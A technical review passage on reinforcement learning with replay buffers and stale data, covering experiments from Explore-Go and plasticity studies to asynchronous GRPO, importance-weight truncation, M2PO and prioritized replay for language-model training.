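The researchers' remedy, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with a period of pure exploration of random length. The agent then tries to solve the task from wherever it has ended up, and it trains only on this part of the episode. Explore-Go improved results on unreachable tasks for both DQN and PPO, even though it left less data to train on. It also beat EDE's continuous exploration, which covered more states but predicted their values less accurately. Choosing between the two by the variety of data in the buffer alone would therefore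 have favored the weaker method. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully separated the effects of coverage and accuracy.

Explore-Go also helped in a first-person maze in the game engine ViZDoom, where training scores were similar with and without it. An earlier paper on the method, *Explore-Go* (2024), reported gains in some Procgen games but not in others. Most of the successes are in tasks where the agent has to reach a place or position, so the method may not work as well on other kinds of tasks.

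Copying a finished policy is one way to study the data without the moving targets. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) trained new networks to imitate an agent that had stopped learning, a process called distillation. Copies trained on more varied states from the training tasks did better on new tasks, and averaging several copies helped further. The best of these averaged policies did significantly better than the original agent.

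They also proved a limit on how much performance can drop in tasks with a symmetry. In their example, a robot arm trains with its shoulder at four positions around a goal, 90 degrees apart, and the test can place it at any angle. The limit includes a term for the largest gap between a test angle and the nearest training angle. Going from four positions to eight cuts this term from about 0.77 to 0.39. The limit also gets tighter as the number of copies grows. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, but using varied data and several copies also worked in their experiments with ordinary networks.

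### The lasting cost of shifting data

A replay buffer may become varied only after the network has trained on much narrower data. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) tested whether good data can repair the effects of early training on bad data. The experiment used an image classifier because changing an agent's data also changes how it explores. The classifier made 2,500 passes over its training data, which was altered for the first 1,000 passes and normal for the last 1,500.

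| Data in the first 1,000 passes | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels that change every pass, gradually corrected | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels that stay the same until corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small part of the dataset, growing to all of it | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All four networks fitted the final training data almost perfectly, but a bad start raised test error by up to 58%, and 1,500 passes over good data did not remove the difference. The worst case was also the most similar to training from a replay buffer. Its labels were always correct, but its dataset started small, and the network made as many updates per pass as it would have on the full dataset. It therefore trained many times on a few early images, much as a learner with a high replay ratio trains many times on its first transitions.

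Igl and colleagues suggest that a network tends to reuse features it already has instead of learning better ones. They tested this by training networks on altered data for 700 passes, then on normal data for 800, and varying how useful the features from the first stage were for the real task. When those features were nearly useless (about 30% accuracy on the real task), the final network generalised well. When they were fairly useful (about 60%), it did clearly worse. This is consistent with the network replacing useless features but keeping mediocre ones. It is also evidence against inactive neurons being the main cause, since the networks with the worst start recovered.

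The networks that generalised worse also spread their representation over more directions. The number of independent features can therefore rise as a network gets worse, as it did in Wang's fine-tuning experiments.

The damage was in the network's features, not in its predictions on the training images. When the researchers trained a fresh network to copy those predictions, without the true labels, it did as well on the test set as a network trained on normal data from the start.

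ITER is a reinforcement learning method that periodically trains a new network to imitate the current one and then replace it. Like a reset, this discards old features, but the new network learns what the old one could do instead of having to relearn the task from the replay buffer. On six Procgen games with 500 training levels each, ITER improved PPO's scores on unseen levels. In *Climber* it did so without raising the training score, which suggests that the new network had better features.

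The evidence is weaker for reinforcement learning than for the image classifier. Igl and colleagues note that copying a network into a fresh one can improve test results even when the data never changed, so ITER's gains don't prove that shifting data caused the problem. PPO also has no long-term buffer, so the experiment didn't vary how much old data the agent kept. The results fit with the benefits of a varied buffer, because the worst damage came from training too much on too little data, not from keeping old data for too long.

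### Learning from noisy data

Random errors that average zero should cancel out over many samples, as long as the learner weights early and late samples equally. A learner that overfits its earliest data doesn't do this, so it might suffer more from noise, and methods that preserve plasticity might help more when the data is noisy. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) tested this idea in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*.

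They trained SAC for a million steps on one easy simulated robot task (making a two-legged walker run) and two harder ones (making a four-legged robot run and making a humanoid walk). They added random errors of several sizes to either the sensor readings or the actions, and used replay ratios of 1, 4 and 8. They compared plain SAC with versions that used layer normalisation, resets every 200,000 steps, or both, with five runs of each.

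On the two harder tasks, even mild sensor noise badly hurt plain SAC, while action noise mattered only when it was large. Resets and layer normalisation both improved final scores on these tasks but not on the easy one. The gains were largest for the four-legged robot. With the most sensor noise, all four versions did about equally well on the humanoid.

Averaged over the three tasks, the advantage of resets grew with the amount of sensor noise. This result depends partly on how the researchers scaled the scores. Because noise reduces what any method can achieve, they set random play to 0 and the average of the best version to 1 for each task and noise level. If, for example, random play earns 50 points and the best version earns 850 without noise and 250 with it, a lead of 100 points counts as 0.125 without noise and 0.5 with it. The advantage may therefore have grown relative to what was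 achievable without growing in points. Under action noise, resets still helped, but their advantage did not grow.

Resets alone did better than resets with layer normalisation at every level of sensor noise. This is surprising, because Hussing and colleagues got their best average score by combining resets with a different kind of normalisation. Their tasks had no added noise, which might explain the difference.

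Bordne and Biedenkapp also measured the critic's plasticity during training by testing how quickly it could fit random changes to its own predictions. For the four-legged robot, most of the runs that never improved on random play had lost nearly all their plasticity, and more noise made such losses more common. The pattern was weaker for the humanoid, where many agents failed after only a mild loss of plasticity. On the easy task, sensor noise left agents with more plasticity on average. The researchers suggest that noise stops the network from settling too early on a simple way of moving. The agents with more plasticity did not score higher on this task, where plasticity had a weak negative correlation with final scores.

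The worst failures seem to have come more from runaway value estimates than from a gradual loss of plasticity. With a replay ratio of 4 and the most sensor noise, plain SAC's value estimates for the four-legged robot grew out of control, and training did not recover. Nothing similar happened with the humanoid, where the choice of method also mattered less. Very large targets can destroy plasticity, so the low plasticity in the failed runs may partly result from the runaway values. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers did not change plasticity and value estimates separately.

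Noisy data generally did not harm agents with a replay ratio of 8 more than agents with a ratio of 1, which is evidence against the idea that heavy reuse makes a network memorise noise. Sensor noise seems to be harmful at any of these ratios. The main comparisons use each method's best ratio, so they show how well resets work with a well-chosen ratio, not at a fixed one.

The kind of noise matters as well as the amount. Rare, large changes in the reward produce large errors, and prioritised sampling replays experiences with large errors more often, which is why it did so badly in Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof's noisy games.

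### Disturbances after training

An agent that learns well from noisy data won't necessarily cope with noise later. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite a 2022 study by Glossop and colleagues in which agents learned a simple pole-balancing task. Agents trained with sensor noise did worse than agents trained without it at every noise level tested.

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) contains the most direct test of how a replay setting affects an agent's response to later disturbances. An agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze, walks to the far end and must enter the goal of the same colour. It can remember the signal but soon doesn't need to, because a trained agent takes the upper path after one colour and the lower path after the other, so its position alone shows which goal is right. In the test, a patch of ice in the middle pushes the agent from one path to the other.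 An agent that still uses the signal corrects its course, while one that relies on its position goes to the wrong goal.

Agents trained with PPO at first improved in both versions of the maze, but their scores on the icy one then fell as they settled on fixed routes. DQN with a buffer of 100,000 transitions kept doing well on the ice long after it had found the best routes, but with a buffer of 10,000 its scores there fell too. Results were similar in two other small mazes, with ten runs of each agent.

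The larger buffer helps because it still contains journeys on which position and signal did not match. DQN stopped making random moves after 20,000 steps, so the small buffer held none of those moves by step 30,000. The large buffer would have lost them by step 120,000, so a bigger buffer may only delay the problem in a long enough run. The small buffer was also enough when DQN kept making 10% of its moves at random until the end of training. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the problem in this maze, but random moves were not always enough in one of the other mazes.

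This is strong evidence that buffer capacity can change what an agent relies on, because the large and small buffers led to different behaviour in the same unfamiliar situation. But Suau and colleagues designed the mazes to show the effect and did not try to measure how common it is in realistic tasks. There seems to be no similar test, even a small one, of replay ratio or prioritised sampling.

The result also complicates the case for training on more recent data. Fedus and colleagues found that more recent data raised scores in most Atari games, and the easiest way to get it is to shrink the buffer. In the maze, relying on position doesn't lower the agent's score until something pushes the agent off its usual path, so a designer who chose the buffer size by training score could miss the problem.

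## Experiments on stale data in language-model training

In the maze, old transitions helped because they showed the agent situations that its later policy avoided. Developers of language models, by contrast, mostly accept old data for the sake of speed. The software that generates text fastest is different from the software that trains models. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Asynchronous RLHF* that a specialised library generated text from a seven-billion-parameter model 12 times as fast as a standard training library. It therefore makes sense to run generation and training on separate hardware, but if they take turns, half of the hardware is always idle.

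Running generation and training at the same time avoids making one wait for the other, but the sampler (the copy of the model that writes the responses) then falls behind the learner (the copy that training updates). The waits can be long. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives the example of software-repair tasks in which a single round of generation can take more than 100 minutes.

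### The first measurements

Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a model with 410 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The model wrote $N$ batches of summaries at once and then made one update on each, so the last batch was $N-1$ updates old when the model trained on it. With PPO, the summaries were best at $N = 1$ and about as good at $N = 2$, and they got worse as $N$ rose to 64. At every $N$, the summaries improved by about the same amount for a given distance between the model and its starting point, so staleness seemed to slow learning without changing this trade-off.

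Online DPO, which applies DPO to pairs of the model's own responses, was the only method that still learned reasonably well at $N = 64$. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, tolerated stale data better, but a larger reward model made no difference.

The researchers then built a system that generates data while training on data one update old. It matched the results of ordinary training and was 25% faster for the 2.8-billion-parameter model and about 40% faster for an 8-billion-parameter chatbot. Later experiments have raised the lag from one update to hundreds, mostly on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

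### Clipping, truncated weights and limits on lag

Most corrections for staleness use the importance weight, often computed for each token separately. GRPO's clipping ignores a token once its weight has moved too far in the direction that the response's score favours. Truncation keeps every token but caps its weight, often at 2:

$$w = \min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{learner}}}{\pi_{\text{sampler}}},\ 2\right).$$

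The table shows how much each method would count a token whose probability has tripled or fallen to a third, with clipping at 20%.

| Probability when sampled, and now | Clipping, good response | Clipping, bad response | Truncation, either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, now 30% | ignored | 3 | 2 |
| 30%, now 10% | 0.33 | ignored | 0.33 |

Truncation, like clipping, biases the update in return for less noise. A third option, masking, discards tokens or whole responses with extreme weights.

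A system can also limit the lag itself, by making the learner wait or by discarding data that is too old. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) overlaps generation with training but allows no lag, training each version of the policy only on that version's own responses. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) instead replaces GRPO with a method designed for old data, and reports equal or better results on competition mathematics and code generation. Even with no lag, some mismatch remains because generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights.

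### Staleness and the learning rate

A sampler that is 32 updates behind the learner may be almost identical to it or very different, depending on how much each update changes the model. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* therefore varies both the learning rate and the refresh interval $S$, the number of updates after which the sampler receives a new copy of the learner's weights. It trains Llama models with one and three billion parameters on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, using GRPO with its usual clipping and no other correction for staleness. The table shows the update at which the reward collapsed, which was the same for both models.

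| Refresh interval | Rate $10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate. Every run with a product of $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ or less was stable, and every run at $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more collapsed. The largest stable learning rate is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the interval, so an interval four times as long needs about a quarter of the learning rate. The researchers also proved that, under some smoothness assumptions, the bias from stale data is at most proportional to this product.

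The grid is too coarse to measure the factor of four precisely. At an interval of 8, the limit lies somewhere between $2 \times 10^{-7}$ and $5 \times 10^{-7}$. In extra runs with the larger Llama model, the limit at an interval of 32 was between $8 \times 10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, so the true ratio could be anything from 2 to about 6.

Among the runs that collapsed, the time to collapse was inversely proportional to the learning rate (their product was always $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$), and the refresh interval made no visible difference. At an interval of 32, cutting the rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ only delayed the collapse from update 32 to update 320. The slower run would have looked stable if it had been stopped at update 300. Cutting the rate by another 20% prevented collapse for at least the 1,400 updates of the test, although the same relationship would put the collapse at update 400.

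Giving the sampler new weights did not reset the time to collapse. In the run that took longest to collapse, the sampler had received healthy weights nine times before the failure. The researchers suggest that stale updates push the model further in the direction it has recently moved, so the drift builds up from one refresh to the next. This explanation comes from a simplified model, and they list several measurements that could test it but have not made them.

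The collapse times are also imprecise because the researchers recorded them only in multiples of the refresh interval. At an interval of 32, for example, any collapse in the first 32 updates counts as 32. Some of the agreement between rows comes from this rounding. Most settings had only one run, although three runs of the larger Llama model at an interval of 32 gave identical collapse times at all four rates.

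Qwen3-8B, a larger model trained on different problems, also took longer to collapse at lower learning rates. At an interval of 16, it collapsed at updates 64, 128 and 320 with the three highest rates and was stable at $10^{-7}$ for about 800 updates. These results support the rule about timing but don't test the $1/S$ rule, since the researchers tried only one interval. The collapses came about twice as late as in the Llama models, so a developer can't apply one model's numbers to another.

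### Separating old data from repeated data

An experiment on stale data can easily end up measuring something other than the effect of staleness. *Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) reports a case from experiments that compared a new training method with truncated importance weights, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on grade-school mathematics. Each update was meant to use a batch that the model had generated 32 updates earlier. No such batch existed at the start of training, so the program used the oldest one it had, and the first 33 updates all trained on the same 48 responses. The log recorded only the age of the data, which rose from 0 to 32 as planned.

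With truncated weights, the reward at the end of training was 0.00 in all four runs. Pan then had the model generate 33 batches before training began, so that each update used a new batch as old as those in the earlier runs. The reward rose to 0.70 in both runs, and accuracy on unseen problems rose from 21.5% before training to about 68%. The repetition had therefore caused the failure, since this model could learn from data that was 32 updates old.

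The failure resembles heavy priming in simulated robots, because the reward fell to zero only after update 50, well after the repetition had stopped. The importance weights probably contributed to the failure. Pan's new method, which doesn't use the sampler's probabilities, did about equally well with the faulty queue (0.73 to 0.86) and the corrected one (0.83). As the learner trains repeatedly on the same responses, their probabilities move further from the recorded ones and the weights become more extreme. In the failed runs, many weights approached zero before the updates became unstable.

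Repetition did less damage to some models. Three larger models still reached rewards of 0.57 to 0.82 with the same faulty queue and truncated weights, as did a version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model that trained only a small set of added parameters. The larger models also had lower learning rates, so it isn't clear whether size or learning rate protected them.

Pan tested staleness in a second system, which used a new batch for each update and sent the sampler new weights at fixed intervals. The table shows accuracy after 100 updates, with three runs for each entry.

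| Refresh interval | No correction | Truncated weights |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 74–78% | 76–81% |
| 96 | 10–28% | 76–79% |

At an interval of 96, the uncorrected runs reached 73% to 74% accuracy and then fell after update 80, before the sampler had received any new weights. By the refresh, the sampler's tokens were, on geometric average, at least a thousand times less probable under the learner. The truncated runs differed only in the correction, so this is good evidence that truncation prevented the collapse. An interval of 64 looks safe without any correction, but 100 updates may be too few to tell. In one uncorrected run of 300 updates, accuracy peaked at 82% and ended at 72%.

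These uncorrected runs were supposed to use clipping, but the software compared the learner's probabilities with the learner's own probabilities from just before the update, instead of with the sampler's. With one update per batch, the two are the same, so the weight was always 1 and clipping had no effect in any of 21 runs. The results therefore don't show that clipping fails at this interval. Pan checked several other studies of stale data, including the Llama experiments, and found that they do compare with the sampler's probabilities.

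The Llama formula is far off on the timing here. At Pan's learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, it predicts collapse after 16 updates, but the uncorrected runs lasted more than 80.

### Where truncated weights fail

Truncated weights can also fail when the sampler is refreshed too rarely. Pan (2026), in *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, ran the same model and task for 300 updates. With a refresh every 96 updates, all three runs ended at about 86%. With a refresh every 192, three runs looked healthy for the first 150 updates and climbed to about 80%, but fell sharply between updates 185 and 190 and ended at 61%, 59% and 47%. The refresh at update 192 came too late and copied the damaged learner into the sampler.

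With a refresh every 288 updates, accuracy also fell at about update 190. The failure therefore seems to depend on how old the data gets. If a refresh comes in time, the delay before failure starts again from zero, which did not happen in the Llama experiments. The Llama runs had no truncated weights, which may explain the difference, but the models, batch sizes and learning rates also differed.

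Lowering the learning rate prevented the collapse at an interval of 192, but the model learned less. Accuracy near the end of training averaged 82% at three-quarters of the original rate and 79% at half. Pan got better results by lowering the sampler's temperature to 0.8, which makes it pick less probable tokens less often. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the cooler sampler picks them 94% and 6% of the time. The learner's objective stayed the same, and the importance weights used the adjusted probabilities. At an interval of 192, accuracy with the cooler sampler averaged 85.7%, the same as with the normal sampler and a refresh every 96 updates.

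Pan's explanation is that the learner's and sampler's probabilities drift apart fastest on improbable tokens, and sampling at a lower temperature produces fewer of them. The method thus works by making the training data less varied, which could have drawbacks that a test on grade-school mathematics would not reveal. Lowering the temperature further, to 0.6, gave no extra protection. The correction was still needed at lower temperature, since all three runs without truncated weights collapsed even at an interval of 96. At an interval of 288, accuracy fell sharply at every temperature.

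A seven-billion-parameter model failed sooner, after about 120 updates of lag without cooling and 180 with it. Pan predicted from these two runs that an interval of 144 would be too long for the normal sampler but not for the cooler one. The prediction held in both pairs of runs up to the first refresh, although one cooled run dropped temporarily later. Noukhovitch and colleagues had found that larger models cope better with stale data, but they used online DPO and a summarisation task. Model size alone is therefore a poor guide to how much lag is safe.

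### How much lag training can tolerate

Zheng and colleagues tested a much longer lag, storing each response for at least 256 updates before training on it once. Each of the first 256 updates used a different batch of responses from the original model, which avoided the repetition in Pan's queue. They trained six models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems.

GRPO with its usual clipping stayed stable at this lag but scored lower than with fresh data. Without clipping, the model at first learned much faster, sometimes as fast as with fresh data, but then collapsed. Clipping was evidently discarding some useful information in the old responses.

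The researchers analysed 90 million training tokens to find out what clipping discarded. The tokens with the most extreme weights tended to be those where the model was least certain what to write next. The most frequently clipped tokens under GRPO included "First", "Thus" and "simplify", which start or connect steps in an argument. On the largest model, clipping removed 1.22% of tokens with stale data and 0.05% with fresh data. Stale data can therefore change which parts of a response the model learns from, even when training looks stable.

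*BAPO* (2025) also found that GRPO clips more tokens and becomes less stable as the data gets staler. The model's choices also lost variety faster, which leaves it fewer alternatives to explore.

Zheng and colleagues' method, M2PO, ignores fewer tokens by setting a limit for the whole batch. It calculates the average squared logarithm of the importance weights $r_i$ over $n$ tokens:

$$M_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\log r_i)^2.$$

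If this average is above 0.04, M2PO removes the token with the largest value and repeats until the average is below the limit. Like clipping, it applies this only to tokens that are moving in the direction their response's score favours. Suppose a batch has 98 tokens with a weight of 1.1, one with a weight of 1.5 and one with a weight of 20, all from good responses. The average is 0.10, so M2PO removes the token with a weight of 20, which lowers the average to 0.01, and keeps the rest. Clipping at 20% would also have ignored the token with a weight of 1.5.

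The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |

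M2PO with old data roughly matched or beat GRPO with fresh data on every model. This doesn't show that old data is better, because M2PO may be a better algorithm, and the table has no results for it with fresh data. The "fresh" data was also up to three updates old.

The scores come from the checkpoint with the best average on the same benchmarks, so they would not show a later decline. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports such a decline for M2PO at a lag of only 32 updates. M2PO probably uses stale data much better than GRPO does, but it may not be stable in every setup.

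These results on clipping conflict with those from the Llama experiments. Zheng and colleagues' clipped runs did not collapse at a lag of 256 updates, while the Llama runs collapsed with refresh intervals of 8 to 32 despite clipping. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) supports Zheng and colleagues, finding that tight clipping is stable but loses useful information, while runs with looser clipping learn fast and then collapse. None of these studies explains why the Llama runs collapsed.

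*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* traces the collapse to updates that repeatedly push down the probability of low-scoring responses. Fresh data limits these updates because a model soon stops writing responses it has learned to avoid, but an old sampler keeps supplying them. The paper's remedy is to drop certain low-scoring responses. Pan's version drops those containing a token whose probability has fallen more than ten-thousandfold. At an interval of 192, this prevented the collapse and gave an average accuracy of 83.7%, slightly below the cooler sampler's 85.7%.

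In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) focus on noise in the updates. They weighted whole responses and truncated the weights at 8, which delayed collapse longer than any other clipping or masking rule they tried. Training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics still collapsed with a maximum lag of 10 updates. Before each collapse, the effective sample size fell, meaning that a few responses dominated each update. Training with Pan's token-level weights lasted much longer, probably in part because those weights avoid multiplying many small differences together.

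Huang and colleagues' remedy reduces the learning rate when this happens:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta\sqrt{\frac{\text{effective sample size with stale data}}{\text{effective sample size with fresh data}}}.$$

If staleness cuts the effective sample size to a quarter, the method halves the learning rate. The Llama experiments showed that longer lags need lower rates, and this rule adjusts the rate automatically for each batch. The method also compares each response with a weighted average reward, in which the responses that affect the update most count for more. The table compares the method with training on fresh data.

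| Test | Maximum lag | Accuracy, fresh | Accuracy, stale | GPU-hours, fresh | GPU-hours, stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

In the last row, the stale run was 2.5 times as fast in total but about 1.8 times as fast per update, because it also made fewer updates (220 instead of 300).

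Training also stayed stable with a maximum lag of 128 and matched the results with fresh data. This figure isn't directly comparable with Zheng and colleagues' 256, which was the minimum age of the data once training was under way. With a maximum lag of 128, most of the data could be much fresher.

Tolerating a longer lag did not make this system faster, because the hardware was already fully busy at a lag of 10. A longer lag would be more useful when responses take hours or when a developer trains across several data centres. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that training across data centres becomes easier if the learner can send its weights to the sampler less often.

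## Experiments on replay buffers for language models

Most experiments on stale data train on each response only once, no matter how old it is. A replay buffer also lets the learner train on the same response several times. Such reuse is standard for agents that play games, but Yang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning for language models as almost entirely on-policy, which is simple but uses data inefficiently. They think generation takes relatively few resources, because a language model needs no robot or simulator to write a response. But *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation can take around 80% of training time, so reusing responses could save a lot of computation.

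### How much computation a buffer can save

*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay*, the paper with the formula for the best amount of reuse, also tested a simple buffer. Some hardware continuously generates responses and adds them to the buffer, while other hardware trains on responses drawn uniformly at random from it, as in DQN. When trained on competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B reached the same accuracy with a well-chosen buffer as without one, using up to about 40% less computation.

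*RL Experience Replay* (2026), a blog summary of the paper, gives an example in which six workers generate responses and two train on them. Adding a buffer changes the split to five and three. If $W$ workers generate and $T$ train, the compute per update is proportional to $1 + W/T$, which falls by a third, from 4 to 2.67.

If the six-to-two split between generation and training keeps all the hardware busy, generating a response must take three times as much computation as training on it. Reuse is therefore light with the five-to-three split, where the learner uses each response 1.8 times on average. An even split would halve the computation per update, but the learner would use each response three times.

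Replay made each update slightly less effective, so the saving depends on how many extra updates the model needs. With five and three, a run can make 50% more updates for the same computation, so replay saves computation if the model needs fewer extra updates than that. Larger buffers slowed learning further but made it more stable, and some of these runs reached a higher peak accuracy.

Replay also kept the model's outputs more varied. A common measure of this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With eight attempts, the first model solves either problem almost every time, but the second still scores 50%. *RL Experience Replay* reports that the buffer improved pass@k for larger $k$ more than it improved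 pass@1.

### Whether old responses restrain overfitting

Training on fresh responses can narrow a model's outputs through a feedback loop. Suppose a model can solve a type of problem with algebra or geometry, and both work equally well. It uses each half the time at first, but algebra happens to do better in a few batches, and the model starts using it 90% of the time. A fresh batch now contains nine algebraic solutions for each geometric one, so the model gets little further practice with geometry. A buffer filled before the shift still contains equal numbers of both.

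This variety may not survive the correction for old data. The importance weights, 1.8 for algebra and 0.2 for geometry, turn the even mixture back into nine to one, so a full correction would cancel the benefit on average.

GRPO's clipping makes the correction incomplete. With a limit of 20%, clipping removes the old algebraic successes from the update, because their probability has already risen by 80%, but it keeps the geometric ones at a weight of 0.2. The old successes then reinforce only the geometric approach, which the model has been using less and less. This example treats a whole solution as one choice, whereas GRPO usually weights each token separately, but it shows one way old data could slow the narrowing.

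The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. *RL Experience Replay* says that stale data stops the model from overfitting its own latest outputs, and that this delays or prevents the collapse that often follows peak accuracy. However, the larger buffers also slowed learning, which can itself delay a collapse. In the Llama experiments on stale data, cutting the learning rate to a tenth delayed the collapse tenfold without any replay. A model that has learned less also tends to keep more of its original variety.

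The gains in pass@k are somewhat better evidence, because the model became more accurate as well as more varied. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing a replay run with a fresh-data run at a lower learning rate and measuring variety when both reach the same accuracy.

### Why replay sometimes slows learning

Tian and colleagues got a worse result from a cruder form of replay. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems and filled a fixed share of each batch with responses from the previous step. The model learned more slowly and reached lower final performance than it did without replay.

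Those responses were only one step old, so staleness is unlikely to be the main cause. A more likely one is that they took the place of new responses. A formula from the same paper helps to show why this matters. Let $v_F$ be the variance of an update computed from new responses, $v_R$ the variance of one computed from replayed responses, and $\Delta$ the systematic error in the replayed part. If the replayed part has a weight of $a$ in the combined update, the expected squared error is at most

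$$(1-a)^2 v_F + a^2\,(v_R + \Delta^2),$$

which is smallest when $a = v_F/(v_F + v_R + \Delta^2)$.

Suppose a full batch of new responses gives a variance of 1, so half a batch gives 2. If the replayed half also has a variance of 2 and $\Delta^2$ is 1, the best weight for the replayed half is 0.4 and the error is 1.2. That is much lower than the 2 from the new half alone, but higher than the 1 from a full batch of new responses. Even with no systematic error, replay would only match the full batch. In this model, old responses are useful when new ones are scarce, but they are a poor substitute for new ones that the system could have generated instead. The formula also assumes that the errors of the two halves are uncorrelated, which is optimistic if both come from almost the same policy and the learner has already trained on one of them.

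Tian and colleagues' own system, ReFlow, varies the amount of replay with the supply of new responses. A batch can contain fresh responses from the current policy, stale ones that the learner has not yet used, and replayed ones. The designer sets a maximum share for replayed responses, a lower weight for them in the update, and a maximum age for all data. If the maximum share and the weight are both one half, replayed responses can fill half of a batch but supply only a third of the update. ReFlow can also filter the responses that return to the buffer, but Tian and colleagues left this option off in their experiments and replayed responses at random.

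On clusters of up to 128 GPUs, ReFlow raised throughput to as much as 2.06 times that of existing systems, with similar or better model performance. The gain isn't due to replay alone, because ReFlow also moves GPUs between generation and training within seconds, where restarting them would take minutes. Throughput can also overstate the benefit of replay. If it counts every response that the learner trains on, a system whose batches are half old data can double its throughput without generating anything faster. How quickly accuracy rises over time is a better measure.

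### Replaying the strongest signals

Another way to avoid displacing new data is to add old responses to it. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) keep each fresh batch whole and add half as many replayed responses. They discard any response more than 10 steps old and sample from the rest with probability proportional to the square root of the size of each response's advantage.

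In a group of eight responses with one correct, the correct response has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. In an evenly split group, every advantage is 1 or −1. The learner is therefore about 1.6 times as likely to replay the single correct response as any response from the even group, and 2.6 times as likely to replay it as a wrong response from its own group. A single wrong response among seven correct ones gets the same priority.

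Yoo and colleagues compared this method with plain GRPO and with a buffer that pools new and old responses and draws the whole batch at random. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Random draws from a pool | Large advantages, fresh batch kept whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.2% | 11.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.9% | 15.8% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 26.9% | 29.4% |

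The gain is largest for the 4B model but also least certain, because the standard deviation across runs was 2.25 points. The share of problems that this model solved at least once in 8 or 16 attempts rose more, from 42% to 49%. When Yoo and colleagues switched their own method to pooled batches, its accuracy with the 4B model fell below GRPO's. This supports the view that displacing new responses causes much of the harm. The replay runs also trained on 50% more responses per update than GRPO, so part of the gain may come from larger batches.

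A model trained this way is likely to train on flukes too often. If a response reaches the right answer through bad reasoning while the other seven fail, it gets the highest priority in the group. A correct response also gets the highest priority if the verifier wrongly rejects it but accepts the other seven. Agents trained with prioritised replay had the same weakness in games with rare, noisy rewards. The damage is probably smaller here, because each response leaves the buffer after 10 steps and the learner replays it only about 0.5 times on average.

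Ma and colleagues instead set a response's priority by the size of its reward, multiplied by the exponential age decay described earlier. With their default decay constant of 500, a priority halves about every 350 updates. The learner trains on two replayed batches after each fresh one. The table shows the best score each method reached during training.

| Task | On-policy | Priority without age decay | Priority with age decay |
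|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions with a search engine | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle (simple version) | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| FrozenLake, crossing a grid seen as images | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
| AIME competition mathematics | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Geometry questions with diagrams | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

Without age decay, prioritized replay did worse than no replay in every comparison. The best decay constant depended on the task. In Sokoban, a decay constant of 1,000 lowered the best score to 1.50, and at 1,500 the model did as badly as with no decay. In a text version of FrozenLake, 1,000 worked best. Replay added little when the model could already solve the task, as with grade-school mathematics.

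It is less clear that priority itself helped. None of the comparisons includes a buffer that favours recent responses and ignores their rewards, and the on-policy model made fewer updates from the same responses. Small differences in score may also be noise. In the text version of FrozenLake, a decay constant of 500 gave a best score of 0.305 in one experiment and 0.266 in another, while on-policy training reached 0.297.

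The best score also doesn't show what happens afterward. In the second FrozenLake experiment, performance with age decay alone declined late in training. Adding a partial correction for the uneven sampling raised the best score only to 0.281, but the model kept that score to the end.

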